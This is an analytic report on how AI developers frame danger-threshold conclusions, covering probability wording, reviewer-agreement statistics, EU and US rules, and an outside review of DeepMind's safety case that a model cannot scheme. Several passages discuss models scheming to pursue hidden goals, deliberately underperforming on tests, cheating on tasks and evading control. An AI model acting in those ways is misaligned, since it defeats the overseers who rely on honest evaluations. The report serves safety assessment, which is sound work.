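Most people in these experiments were members of the public. The readers who matter most for a threshold conclusion are specialists, but expertise doesn't reliably solve the problem. In *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, 10 of 19 professional avalanche forecasters took "likely" to mean 50% or less, and one took it to mean that 8 slopes out of 100 would avalanche. They may have thought that even 10% is a high probability for an avalanche. Biosecurity specialists could easily interpret "likely" the same way when the event is a catastrophe. Wintle and colleagues cite research finding that weather forecasters, who are trained to match particular words to particular numbers, still vary as much as other people when the context changes.

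The more serious difficulty is that the experiments only asked people what the authors meant. A reviewer can understand a developer's estimate perfectly and still reject it. Reviewers have to agree on what the developer believes before they can argue about the same claim, but that agreement doesn't give them the same standard of proof.

When a threshold is vague, readers can disagree about what is being predicted, even if the probability is given as a number. Budescu and colleagues give the example of the panel's statement that a large abrupt change in an ocean current is very unlikely this century. Readers may disagree about how big a change is "large" and how fast is "abrupt", as well as about what "very unlikely" means. In the experiment, people gave "likely" a higher probability in a sentence about "the most extreme hot nights", which is vague, than in one about a 4-metre rise in sea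 level. The two sentences also differ in other ways, so this is only weak evidence that vagueness caused the difference.

This would affect how the virologist and the biosecurity officer from the earlier example judge a threshold conclusion. Suppose the developer writes that there is a 10–20% chance that its model can significantly help a beginner make a dangerous virus. Both read the range correctly, but they disagree about what "make" and "significantly help" mean. They are therefore estimating the probability of different events, and the virologist's own estimate might be 2% and the officer's 80%. Narrowing the range would not bring them any closer, but defining the event would at least show them where they disagree.

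An experiment could separate these effects by giving specialists the same test results with differently worded conclusions. Each specialist would need to estimate what probability the developer meant, give their own probability, and judge whether the model needs stronger safeguards. Existing research provides good reason to expect numbers to improve agreement on what the developer meant. It provides much less evidence about the specialists' own estimates, and very little about whether they would want stronger safeguards.

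### One conclusion in three formats

The table applies these findings to an invented conclusion, using the laboratory study in which six of 20 beginners succeeded with the model's help. That study comes from the rewritten report in the section on reporting standards.

| Format | Conclusion | Evidence for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Words alone | "It is unlikely that the model can significantly help a person with basic laboratory training make a dangerous virus." | Starting point |
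| Words and a range | "It is unlikely (10–20%) that the model can significantly help a person with basic laboratory training make a dangerous virus." | Wintle and colleagues: overlap rose from 32% to 66% with the range in brackets, but only to 39% with a link to a key |
| A range and a defined event | "We estimate a 10–20% chance that at least half of people with basic laboratory training could grow a harmless test virus with the model's help. The range is wide mainly because only 20 people in our study had the model." | Mandel and Irwin: a range alone worked as well as a range with a word. Budescu and colleagues: advice to define the event and explain the uncertainty |

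The change from the first format to the second is the best supported, because several experiments in different countries found the same improvement. The example's range is also narrower than NATO's 10–40% range for "unlikely", and Budescu and colleagues recommend narrowing the standard range wherever the evidence justifies it.

The third format makes several changes at once, and some have better evidence than others. Leaving out "unlikely" should not harm readers' understanding, and it removes a word that nudges them towards concluding that something is safe. Defining the event and giving the reason for the uncertainty are sensible recommendations, but the experiment did not test either directly.

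Defining the event also narrows the claim, because the policy's threshold concerns a dangerous virus and the new sentence concerns a harmless one. The developer would then have to argue that growing the harmless virus is a good substitute for the dangerous work. It could skip that argument when it wrote only "unlikely".

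## How often reviewers agree when they rate the same evidence

Reviewers may disagree about whether the evidence supports a developer's conclusion even when they all understand what the conclusion means. Researchers measure how often this happens by having several people judge the same cases separately and comparing their answers. Nobody seems to have published such a study of conclusions about whether real frontier models have reached danger thresholds. The closest evidence comes from studies in which experts and language models rated scientific criticisms, medical answers, software and dangerous model outputs.

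### Why 90% agreement can mean very little

Suppose two reviewers each read the same 100 model reports and decide whether each model has crossed a capability threshold.

| | Reviewer B: crossed | Reviewer B: not crossed |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A: crossed | 0 | 5 |
| Reviewer A: not crossed | 5 | 90 |

The simplest measure is percent agreement, the share of cases in which both reviewers gave the same verdict. Here it is 90%, even though each reviewer rated five models as dangerous and the two sets had no models in common.

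Two people who each handed out five "crossed" verdicts at random would have done just as well. They would both say "not crossed" for 0.95 × 0.95 of the models and both say "crossed" for 0.05 × 0.05, which adds up to 90.5%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It measures how much of the possible agreement beyond chance the reviewers achieved:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

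Here kappa is (0.900 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about −0.05. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means as much agreement as chance would produce.

If the reviewers had agreed that 45 models had crossed the threshold and 45 had not, and split on the other ten, they would again have agreed on 90% of cases. But they would be expected to agree on only 50% by chance, so kappa would be 0.80. Statisticians call this the prevalence problem, because kappa depends on how common each verdict is. If both reviewers concluded that none of the 100 models had crossed, kappa would be undefined. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) explains that observed and expected agreement would both be 100%, so there would be no way to estimate agreement beyond chance.

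Gwet's AC1 uses the same formula with a different estimate of chance agreement. For two possible verdicts, expected agreement is 2q(1 − q), where q is the average share of "crossed" verdicts. Expected agreement falls as one verdict becomes dominant. In the table q is 0.05, so expected agreement is 9.5% and AC1 is 0.89. AC1 is 0.80 in the evenly split example, so the two coefficients rank the two examples in opposite order.

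AC1 is high in the first example because the reviewers usually give the same verdict. Kappa is near zero because a "crossed" from one reviewer doesn't make a "crossed" from the other more likely. For a danger threshold, the low kappa matters more than the high AC1, since "crossed" is the verdict that triggers safeguards. Calculating agreement separately for each verdict shows the problem. The other reviewer matched none of the ten "crossed" verdicts in the table, but matched 180 of the 190 "not crossed" verdicts, or 95%.

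Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) found nearly the same pattern in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, where 45 scientists assessed individual criticisms from peer reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. For 27 of the papers, a second scientist assessed the same criticisms. The two scientists agreed on whether a human reviewer's criticism was correct in 84.7% of 568 cases. Kappa was only 0.12, while AC1 was 0.81.

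Most of the criticisms were correct, so the two scientists would have agreed in about 83% of cases by chance alone. If both rejected about the same number of criticisms, these figures imply that they agreed a criticism was wrong roughly a dozen times and disagreed 87 times. They agreed much less reliably on which criticisms were wrong than on which were correct.

For criticisms written by AI models, agreement was 87.6%, kappa 0.47 and AC1 0.84. Kappa shows that the scientists agreed much better about which of these criticisms were wrong than they did for the other set. AC1 alone would suggest that they found the two sets about equally easy to judge.

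The scientists also rated the significance of each correct criticism on a three-level scale, and they gave the same rating only 59.9% of the time. Reviewers of a model report make a similar judgment when they decide not just whether a model helped a novice, but whether it helped "significantly".

### Scores, scales and larger groups

Many reviewers give scores instead of choosing between two verdicts, and a one-point difference is less serious than a three-point one. Weighted kappa allows for this by giving partial credit for near misses. Krippendorff's alpha does too, and it also works with any number of raters and with missing ratings. It compares the disagreement that raters showed with the disagreement that chance would produce:

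alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

The intraclass correlation (ICC) is a common measure of agreement for numerical scores. It estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from real differences between the things rated, rather than from differences between raters or random error. The studies below use a version that falls if one rater always scores ten points lower than the others.

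These coefficients can also be misleadingly low when almost all the ratings are the same, which is known as the prevalence problem. In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026), four people rated how chatbots responded, day by day, to a user with worsening delusions. For the four chatbots whose responses hardly changed over the whole period, alpha was close to zero or negative, although the raters agreed about these chatbots more than any others. Because there was almost no real variation to detect, the few disagreements dominated the calculation.

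The choice of weights can also change how strong the agreement appears. For *Beyond Training* (2026), two raters scored seven mechanisms for governing AI on a four-point scale. They matched on five and were one point apart on two. Kappa was 0.53 with no credit for near misses, 0.63 with some and 0.74 with the most generous of the three weightings. On a widely used scale, values above 0.41 are "moderate" and values above 0.61 are "substantial", so the same 14 ratings can get either label. If the raters had matched on one more mechanism, the highest kappa would have risen to 0.87.

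*Measurement Without Validity* (2026) argues that those labels, which come from behavioural science, have no special authority in AI evaluation. They are especially unhelpful for deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold, because reviewers can reach "substantial" agreement overall and still often disagree about the few models near it. Readers can check for such disagreement if a report includes the full table of verdicts.

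### From similar ratings to different verdicts

Reviewers who agree on nearly every detail can still reach opposite conclusions, as *AgentStripes* (Naik, Poudel and colleagues, 2026) shows. It presents a scheme for grading how well developers have engineered an AI agent, a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks. Judges rate up to 40 capabilities, such as whether a run can continue without limit, from 0 to 3. Fixed rules turn these ratings into an overall level from zero to seven stripes.

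Each panel had three judges, all instances of Anthropic's language model Claude, and there were no human raters. The panels assessed 30 publicly available agents using an evidence file with extracts from each agent's documentation and code. Naik and colleagues then compared panels in three ways.

| What changed | Agents | Ratings that matched exactly | Overall levels that matched |
|---|---|---|---|
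| The panel and, for most agents, the evidence file | 22 | 84.1% | 11 of 22 |
| Only the panel | 8 | 90.1% | 8 of 8 |
| The panel, with the new judges confined to the evidence file | 30 | 90.9% | 27 of 30 |

With different evidence files, the panels matched on 84.1% of ratings and were almost never more than one point apart. But they assigned the same level to only half of the agents, and kappa for the levels was 0.09, close to chance.

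Part of the explanation is that the 84.1% covers only capabilities that both panels rated. In another 116 of 871 cases, only one panel gave a rating, usually because the other panel's evidence was missing the relevant file. If those cases count as mismatches, agreement falls to about 75%.

The AgentStripes rules for the overall level then magnify these differences. An agent stays at one stripe if any of six safety capabilities scores below 2, however well it does on everything else. Suppose one panel rates all six at 2 or higher, and another gives the same ratings except for a single 1. The panels agree on five items out of six, but only the first panel's ratings let the agent rise above one stripe. An unrated item has a similar effect, because AgentStripes reports the lower end of the agent's possible range.

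The more items a verdict depends on, the more likely it is that a disagreement on one of them will change it. If two panels matched on each of six items 84% of the time, independently, they would match on all six only about 35% of the time. They could still reach the same verdict in many of the remaining cases, for example when both rated some other item below 2. A rule based on the average rating would be less sensitive to a single disagreement, but it would let high ratings on other items make up for a missing safeguard.

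Some capability thresholds, such as OpenAI's exploit condition for Critical in cybersecurity, have several parts. Two reviewers could agree on all but one part of that condition and still reach opposite verdicts on whether GPT-6 Astra met it.

The levels matched in all eight repeats, which suggests that the evidence file mattered more than the choice of judges. However, Naik and colleagues didn't choose those eight agents at random, and eight matches are compatible with up to 37% of levels changing. The larger comparison of 30 agents is better evidence, and it also supports giving every reviewer the same file. The judges in all three comparisons came from one model family and probably rate evidence in similar ways, so human reviewers might agree less often. The study also doesn't show whether the levels are right.

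Outside critics of model reports, including Anthropic's, have often seen different material, so it helps to check what each reviewer has read before attributing a disagreement to judgement.

### The same ranking with a different line

Reviewers can also rank models in the same order of danger but disagree about which have crossed the threshold. Suppose reviewer A scores five models for how much they would help an attacker, and reviewer B scores each one ten points lower, so their rankings match. If both treat a score of 50 or more as a crossing, a model that A scores at 55 has crossed the threshold for A but not for B.

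| Model | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Same verdict? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40, not crossed | 30, not crossed | Yes |
| 2 | 52, crossed | 42, not crossed | No |
| 3 | 58, crossed | 48, not crossed | No |
| 4 | 66, crossed | 56, crossed | Yes |
| 5 | 80, crossed | 70, crossed | Yes |

The rankings correlate perfectly, and the ICC is 0.82, which many researchers would consider good. The reviewers still disagree on two of the five models, and they will disagree about every model that A scores at least 50 but below 60. The difference in strictness hardly matters if few models are in that range, but if a developer's newest models are all close to the threshold, every verdict could depend on which reviewer rates the model.

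In *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), three experts in chemical and biological safety each scored 50 conversations for how well a model had resisted attempts to extract dangerous help, and 50 answers for how useful they would be to someone planning harm. They did not know which model had produced the material. Their scores differed, but agreement was high, with an intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) of 0.91 for the conversations and 0.85 for the answers.

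| | Expert means, out of 100 | Language model's mean |
|---|---|---|
| Resistance to attack | 62.9, 62.1 and 51.2 | 82.5 |
| Harmfulness of answers | 46.1, 43.7 and 36.3 | 60.4 |

One expert consistently gave lower marks, scored in steps of five and never used the top of the harm scale. If a rule had required an average resistance score of at least 60, two experts would have passed this set of conversations and the third would have failed it. A low resistance score means that a model is easier to misuse, but a low harm score means that its answers are less dangerous. The expert who gave lower marks was therefore the most worried about the models' defences and the least worried about their answers.

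A language model scored the same material 23.8 points higher than the experts' average for resistance and 18.4 points higher for harm. It ranked the items in a broadly similar order, with correlations of 0.78 for resistance and 0.63 for harm. Jin and colleagues therefore use it to compare models, not to measure absolute risk. With a hypothetical pass mark of 70 for average resistance, the language model would have passed a set of conversations that all three experts would have failed.

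Subtracting 23.8 points from all the model's resistance scores would not solve the problem, because the gap was 17 points for conversations the model rated safe, 31 for borderline ones and 40 for unsafe ones. The correction would be least reliable for the unsafe conversations, which matter most.

In medicine, too, two language models ranked other models very similarly but often disagreed about individual answers. *WHBench* (2026) used them to mark answers to questions about women's health as correct, partly correct or incorrect. Their rankings had a correlation of 0.92, but they gave the same mark to only 51.6% of answers. Averaging over many answers cancels out much of this disagreement, which helps when comparing models. But a threshold conclusion often concerns one model, so the reviewer has to decide which results would cross the threshold.

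In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, Afrasyab (2026) deleted the second half of the user's last message in medical conversations and tested whether the model's answer acknowledged the gap. Three doctors judged the same 50 answers without knowing which model had written them. Afrasyab, one of the three, accepted 54%, and the two independent clinicians accepted 52% and 70%.

The two independent clinicians agreed on 37 of the 50 answers, with a kappa of 0.47. Their acceptance rates show that the more lenient clinician accepted 11 of the other 13 answers and the stricter one accepted two, so most of their disagreement was a difference in strictness. If a hospital required a model to handle at least 60% of such cases properly, the model would pass on the lenient clinician's ratings and fail on the strict one's.

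Neither clinician has necessarily made a mistake, since they may weigh missed dangers and false alarms differently. But a reader who sees only one reviewer's verdict can't tell how much of it comes from the evidence and how much from that reviewer's strictness.

### Bringing reviewers closer together

Before they start, reviewers can compare their standards by rating worked reference cases, which are examples whose verdict an expert group has already agreed on and explained. For *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), eight people from universities and industry rated threats to a system that lets AI agents make payments. After each person completed two practice examples, they put the threats in the same severity band 92.3% of the time.

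By contrast, the two experts in *MedSkillAudit* (2026) had no such examples when they rated 75 add-on skills for medical research agents. They recommended the same outcome for only 28 skills, and their scores differed by 13.8 points on average. The paper links this disagreement partly to the missing reference cases.

The contrast between these studies is encouraging but weak evidence, because the tasks had little else in common. The payment raters also answered 21 narrow questions about each threat, and a formula calculated the severity from their answers. Using the questions and formula may have helped more than the practice did. A stronger test would have all reviewers rate the same reports and give reference cases to a randomly chosen half of them.

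The most useful cases would be close to the capability threshold. Reviewers A and B already agreed about obviously harmless and obviously dangerous models, so those cases would not have helped them. A case that the expert group scored at 50 would show them whether A was too generous or B too harsh, or whether they needed to discuss what the score means. Someone outside the developer should help choose the cases, because otherwise the developer could teach every reviewer its own degree of strictness.

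Training can improve agreement by explaining the criteria and correcting misreadings. Kim and colleagues gave their scientists written guidelines but no training or practice session, so better preparation might have raised agreement. Training can help less when experts understand the criteria but disagree about what is right. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three experts rated the safety of mental-health AI. Agreement was poor on every factor, with all single-rater ICCs below 0.40, and the experts disagreed most about the highest-stakes items. Their disagreements followed a pattern, which the paper attributes to different views of what an AI system should do for a patient.

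Such experts could not settle whose view to adopt by practicing more. The virologist and the biosecurity officer in the earlier example have the same problem with "make a dangerous virus". Someone with authority over the policy has to decide whether "make" includes obtaining the materials, and reviewers can then learn to apply that decision consistently.

Reviewers should also record their scores before they discuss them. For *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026), two people judged the behaviour of AI agents that operate phones, without seeing each other's answers or knowing which model they were judging. The researchers calculated agreement from those first answers and only then asked a third expert to settle the uncertain cases. If reviewers talk first, a confident or senior colleague can sway the others, and nobody can later recover what each would have said separately. High agreement may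 then show only that the discussion produced a consensus.

Discussion is still valuable after reviewers have recorded their first scores. Reviewers can point out evidence that others missed or discover that they read a question differently. They should discuss reassuring answers as well as alarming ones, which Anthropic did not do when it followed up its survey on Claude Opus 4.6.

In adjudication, a third person or an agreed rule settles the remaining disputes, as a majority vote sometimes did in the STREAM audit. This produces a single verdict but doesn't show that reviewers agree, and the verdict can depend on how strict the rule is. Afrasyab compared several ways of combining the verdicts of four language models. When two of the four votes were enough to accept an answer, the combined verdict accepted 16 answers that the stricter clinician had rejected. When all four votes were required,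 it accepted only eight such answers, but it rejected three that the clinician had accepted, up from one. The sample is too small to show which rule is best.

In *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026), two assessors rated the strength of 30 security controls from 0 to 3. They gave the same score to 60% of the controls and were within one point of each other on all but one. After adjudication, ambiguous cases received the lower score, so doubts counted against the system under review. The assessors disagreed mainly when documents described a control but contained nothing they could inspect to confirm it. Telling them in advance whether a written description is enough might have prevented some of those disagreements, and a developer can set such a rule before seeing the scores.

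The easiest remedy is to publish the spread of reviewers' judgements. Suppose three reviewers score a model at 44, 52 and 57 against a cut-off of 50. If the report states only that reviewers concluded the model had crossed the threshold, readers can't tell that one reviewer disagreed, or that a slightly stricter scorer could have reversed the majority. If the scores were 14, 22 and 27, the reviewers would be just as far apart, but readers wouldn't need to worry about the verdict because all three scores would be well below the cut-off.

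Publishing the spread of reviewers' ratings lets readers judge whether the disagreement matters. If the same reviewers score several models, readers can also see which reviewers are consistently strict. A developer could then report how the verdict would change with each reviewer's standard, without deciding which reviewer is right.

### Testing agreement on real threshold conclusions

Outside reviews of frontier models have mostly looked for faults in a safety argument rather than measured how often reviewers agree about it. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes one such review. It examined Google DeepMind's argument that a model was unable to scheme, meaning to pursue hidden goals by deceiving people. Two members of the review team took separate branches of the argument, listed possible objections and then criticised each other's work.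 This is an efficient way to find faults, but to measure agreement, both reviewers would have had to assess the same branch before seeing each other's conclusions.

Scientific publishing offers a better model for such a study. In 2014 and again in 2021, the machine-learning conference NeurIPS sent about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees. According to Kim and colleagues, one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. The test compared final decisions, which reflected any agreement the members of each committee had reached among themselves. Two panels could judge model reports in the same way, using the same evidence file and without knowing what the developer had concluded.

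How often the panels agreed would depend on which reports they rated. If nearly all the models were far below their thresholds, the panels could agree on 90% of them without ever agreeing that a model had crossed its threshold. Researchers could include more borderline models to test directly whether the panels agree on crossings, but agreement would then probably be lower than on a typical set of reports. The study would also need a fair number of reports, because agreement on 18 out of 20 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 68% to 99%.

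## What laws and outside reviews require of a conclusion

The European Union, California and New York regulate the companies that build the most advanced AI models and let these companies define their own capability thresholds. The rules differ in how much of its reasoning a company must disclose, who can read that reasoning, and whether someone outside the company must check it.

### Europe's Code of Practice

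The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate them and to reduce "systemic" risks, such as large-scale threats to public health or security. Emmerson and colleagues point out that the Act names a loose set of risks without specifying which tests count as evidence about them. The Code of Practice adds detail, and companies may sign it to help show that they comply with the Act, although signing isn't conclusive proof. *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025) reproduces the final text of July 2025.

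A company that signs the Code must define tiers for each systemic risk, including weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. These tiers, which work much like capability thresholds, must be "measurable" and based on what a model can do, and at least one must lie above the model's current level. The company must also justify its claim that using them keeps the risk acceptable. The Code's glossary doesn't define "measurable", so a company could argue that "meaningful" help to novices qualifies.

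The company must also leave a safety margin for weak elicitation, later improvements to the model and safeguards that fail. The Code doesn't set a minimum margin, but the hypothetical developer whose model scored 62% against a cut-off of 75% would have to explain why 13 percentage points is enough.

Before release, the company must send a model report to the AI Office, the EU body that oversees these models. Among other things, the report must contain:

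- a detailed justification for considering the risks acceptable, including the safety margin
- the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold
- all relevant test results, with the scoring method, the elicitation and any human baselines
- at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation.

The second item resembles STREAM's falsification criterion, but it concerns conditions that could later undo the verdict. None of the 20 reports scored for *Audit Cards* stated such conditions. If one of them occurs, the company must update its report. It must also update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months, with a few exceptions.

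The Code also limits when a developer can reuse a conclusion from an earlier model. The new model must score no higher than the old one on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor gains that don't materially increase the risk. The old model must have been through the full assessment or have been on the market before the Code appeared. This makes it harder for a series of small improvements to go unexamined, because each new model must be compared with one that meets this condition.

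Other parts of the Code are more lenient. A company may express its risk estimate in words alone, and the Code gives "probability: unlikely" as an acceptable example. Experiments on readers suggest that two officials could interpret that phrase very differently. The Code mentions large samples, statistical power and agreement between raters as ways to show that a test is rigorous, but it doesn't specifically require any of them.

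CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers it critical that companies define their tiers in advance, so that they can't adjust their tolerance for risk just before a release. But the Code allows a company to revise its safety policy, including the tiers, even then, as long as it records how and why. The AI Office could therefore see a late change.

### California and New York

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires large developers to publish a safety policy that describes how they approach "defining and assessing thresholds" for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. With each new frontier model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments, the results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. They can include these summaries in a system card.

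The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, certain serious acts without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control. This definition gives every developer the same harm to consider, but each still decides how capable a model must be before that harm becomes a real possibility.

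The definition also sets a baseline by excluding information that people can already find in much the same form outside general-purpose AI models. A developer therefore can't dismiss a dangerous answer just because last year's model gave it too. OpenAI's comparison with the tools of 2021 has a similar effect.

Developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but the ban exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. The ban could be hard to apply. For example, Anthropic's "none of 16" counted someone who never directly answered the question, but a court might not consider an error about one answer material.

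A developer that makes a material change to its safety policy must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. This requirement would cover a rewritten capability threshold, but it might not cover a score cut-off that appears only in a system card, like the one for virus protocols that Anthropic lowered after a near miss.

New York's RAISE Act closely follows California's law. Its revised text, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), uses the same definition of catastrophic risk. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the safety policies and model reports that the two states require are identical. The one difference in wording is that New York requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle thresholds, while California requires them to describe only how they approach thresholds.

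Earlier drafts of New York's RAISE Act would have required outside audits, but legislators dropped the requirement from the final law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Pozza, Scott and White (2026) report in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* that the law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives a new state office the power to make rules. The office could use that power to expand the requirements.

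| | EU Code of Practice | California and New York |
|---|---|---|
| Common capability threshold | No. Companies define measurable tiers and justify them | No. Companies describe how they define and assess thresholds |
| Reasons for the conclusion | Detailed justification, safety margin and conditions that would undo it | Summaries of assessments and results |
| Outside evaluation | Required, with two exceptions | Not required, but companies must disclose how far outsiders took part |
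| Who sees the evidence | The AI Office gets the full report. The public gets a summary where the risks make one necessary | The public gets the summaries, from which companies may cut trade secrets and other sensitive details |

The section on reporting standards described an invented developer whose conclusion was two vague sentences. To comply in California, the developer would probably only need to add short summaries of the tests and the 62% score, and state whether outsiders took part. Under the EU Code, the AI Office would also learn the safety margin, the experts' average of 50% and the conditions under which the conclusion would no longer hold. The public might still see little more than the original two sentences.

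### The American draft on benchmark tests

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has drafted AI 800-2, voluntary guidance on automated benchmark tests. It was still an initial public draft in March 2026, when Princeton University researchers commented on it. The draft covers choosing a test, running it and reporting the results. It advises evaluators to quantify their uncertainty, share the details of their tests and qualify their claims, but it doesn't set a danger threshold.

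Some of this advice would improve threshold conclusions. The draft suggests that evaluators consider publishing results for individual questions as well as averages, and it treats releasing full transcripts of a model's work as an emerging practice. Transcripts would let outsiders check whether the model solved a task or cheated. The draft also notes that assessments of serious risks may need to focus on a model's best or worst behaviour instead of its average.

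The Princeton researchers wanted NIST to go further and treat reliability as a separate goal. They tested 14 models in more than 500 benchmark runs and found that reliability had improved only marginally while accuracy rose steadily. They recommended that reliability thresholds inform deployment decisions, as they do for aircraft. This makes sense for a system that people depend on, but it could be misleading for misuse, because an attacker can keep trying.

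The draft is also limited to automated benchmarks, so it doesn't cover staff surveys or laboratory trials with novices.

### What outside evaluators conclude

An outside evaluator can judge whether a model has crossed the developer's threshold, report a measurement, or assess the developer's reasoning. A developer that mentions "external testing" may have received any of these.

METR concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. Irregular counted how many security challenges GPT-6 Astra solved, and readers had to work out what those counts meant for OpenAI's Critical threshold. METR's review of Anthropic's February risk report mainly assessed the report's reasoning.

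California and New York require developers to disclose only the extent of outside involvement. A company could report that an evaluator had tested its model without adding that the evaluator never considered the threshold. If the evaluator had disagreed with the verdict, omitting the disagreement might count as misleading, but neither law expressly requires developers to report it.

The EU Code is stricter. A company must have qualified outside evaluators test its model unless the model is no riskier than one already assessed, or the company searched early and found nobody suitable. If it found nobody, it must allow for the extra uncertainty. The evaluators must be financially independent of the company and free from its control when they reach their conclusions. The company must also include any available outside reports, subject to confidentiality agreements. But the Code doesn't require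 the evaluators to rule on whether the model has reached a tier, so a company can comply without any outsider having endorsed its conclusion.

Under the Code, when outsiders study a model after its release, the company also generally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. That rule probably wouldn't apply to METR's review of Anthropic's risk report, which Anthropic had the right to veto, because METR was reviewing a document rather than a model.

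### An outside review of Google's safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Google DeepMind published one for Gemini 2.5 Pro, arguing that the model couldn't cause severe harm by scheming. It reasoned that a model would need both to understand its own situation and to hide its actions as well as the most skilled humans, and it used test results to argue that Gemini lacked at least one of these abilities.

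*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* describes how six reviewers spent about a day a week on the safety case for three months. They first read it separately and listed their concerns. They then examined its scope and logic, worked out for themselves how the model could cause harm, weighed the evidence and wrote three opposing arguments. Google clarified its main claim at the start and was able to comment on a draft, but the reviewers otherwise relied on public documents.

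Those documents left several basic questions open:

- Purpose. The team couldn't tell whether Google had used the argument to decide on deployment or had published it only as research.
- Harm. Google hadn't defined "severe harm" in the safety case. The reviewers chose their own definition: losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident.
- System. "AI model" could mean the language model alone, or the model together with its tools, memory and safeguards.
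- Setting. "Internal deployment" could mean use by a few research teams or by all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees.
- Duration. Google didn't explain what behaviour would make the argument invalid, although developers are actively improving some of the abilities it assumed Gemini lacked.

The argument's purpose is especially important because it affects the standard of proof. The reviewers applied the standard for a deployment decision, and their method aims to leave no credible doubt that could change the conclusion. That standard is reasonable if Google relied on the argument to deploy the model, but very strict for an exploratory research paper. Two reviewers who assumed different purposes could agree on all the evidence and still disagree about whether it was sufficient.

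The reviewers found moderate support for the claim that Gemini did poorly on the abilities Google had tested, but only weak support for the claim that it would lack those abilities in real use. They also tried to estimate how much more likely the results would be if Google's claims were true than if they were false, as Kaur recommends. They found this useful for examining the evidence but didn't publish any numbers, because their estimates were too subjective and the pieces of evidence overlapped.

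They also challenged Google's assumption that people under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm, citing a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike that crashed 8.5 million computers in 2024 and a software error that cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 2012. CrowdStrike is the better example because estimated losses were at least $2 billion in Britain alone, while Knight Capital's loss was less than half the reviewers' $1 billion minimum. Both were accidents, so they show that serious errors can get past ordinary controls but provide less evidence about whether a scheming model could do the same repeatedly.

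The reviewers found important gaps in the argument but did not conclude that Gemini was dangerous. With so many objections unresolved, they felt unable to assess either the remaining risk or how much confidence Google's claim deserved. Google could have filled some of the gaps with a few sentences about the purpose, the harm and the setting, but others are much harder to fill. For example, the reviewers wanted proof that Gemini hadn't deliberately underperformed, but OpenAI has admitted that it probably couldn't reliably catch this in Astra.

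This review also took about four person-months for a single round of comments, while Anthropic released Opus 5.5 only three weeks after Mythos 5.1. A larger team could work faster, but the reviewers don't know whether a much quicker review is possible. They suggest that a team in close contact with the developer could return an incomplete argument early and ask for the missing information before doing the rest of the review.

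### Whether every developer should use the same threshold

A common threshold would make models easier to compare. In the policies that METR collected, Microsoft would rate a model as Critical if it significantly lowered the barriers to a low-skilled person making and using a known biological weapon, while OpenAI would rate the same ability as High. A government that received both companies' reports would have to work out how the labels correspond before it could tell which model was more dangerous.

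Companies would also be less able to redefine danger, as Anthropic did when it reworded CB-2. Raman and colleagues want their proposed limits to apply to every developer. Google DeepMind accepts part of this argument, having written that whether a harm is severe "isn't a matter for Google DeepMind to decide" but one for society.

The California Legislature found that developers' voluntary reports were not all consistent or sufficient. It called for "standardized" reporting but left the companies to set the thresholds.

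Microsoft defends that flexibility by saying that understanding of frontier risks is "nascent and evolving". The measurement problems described in earlier sections support its caution. Emmerson and colleagues also accept that reasonable experts may disagree about which benchmarks provide the best evidence of a systemic risk.

Another objection is that deployments differ. The reviewers of Google's safety case argue that the necessary rigour depends on how severe the harm could be, how widely people use the system and how well they can control it. The same model might therefore need stronger evidence of safety if it runs throughout a large company than if a small team uses it under close supervision. The Princeton researchers similarly note that 90% accuracy may be enough for an assistant that a person checks but too low for a system that works alone.

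A common threshold could also become outdated. In its draft, NIST describes the science of AI measurement as "rapidly developing" and expects its own advice to change. OpenAI may now retire its tests of tacit knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting. If a law written in 2025 had required developers to use those tests, they would have had to keep running them until legislators replaced them, even though regulators would learn little from the results.

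These objections are stronger against a common score cut-off than against a common capability threshold. A cut-off depends on the test, the scoring and the elicitation, all of which change quickly. A capability threshold such as "a model that enables a person with basic training to make a known biological weapon" describes an ability that would remain dangerous whichever test evaluators used. How a model is deployed affects which safeguards it needs, but not whether it has that ability.

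Even with a common definition, reviewers might disagree about its terms, such as what counts as "expert-level assistance" in California's law. But a regulator could settle such a question once for every company, whereas each developer can currently answer it in its own policy.

A common definition of danger would matter more if governments could block a release, as Dario Amodei has proposed. A regulator that relied on each company's own thresholds might have to block one model and allow another with the same abilities because the second company had defined danger more narrowly. Developers could still propose the tests and cut-offs, as long as they justified them before seeing the results. The regulator would also have to decide how strong the evidence must be, because two companies could use the same definition and test but require very different levels of confidence before declaring a model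 safe.
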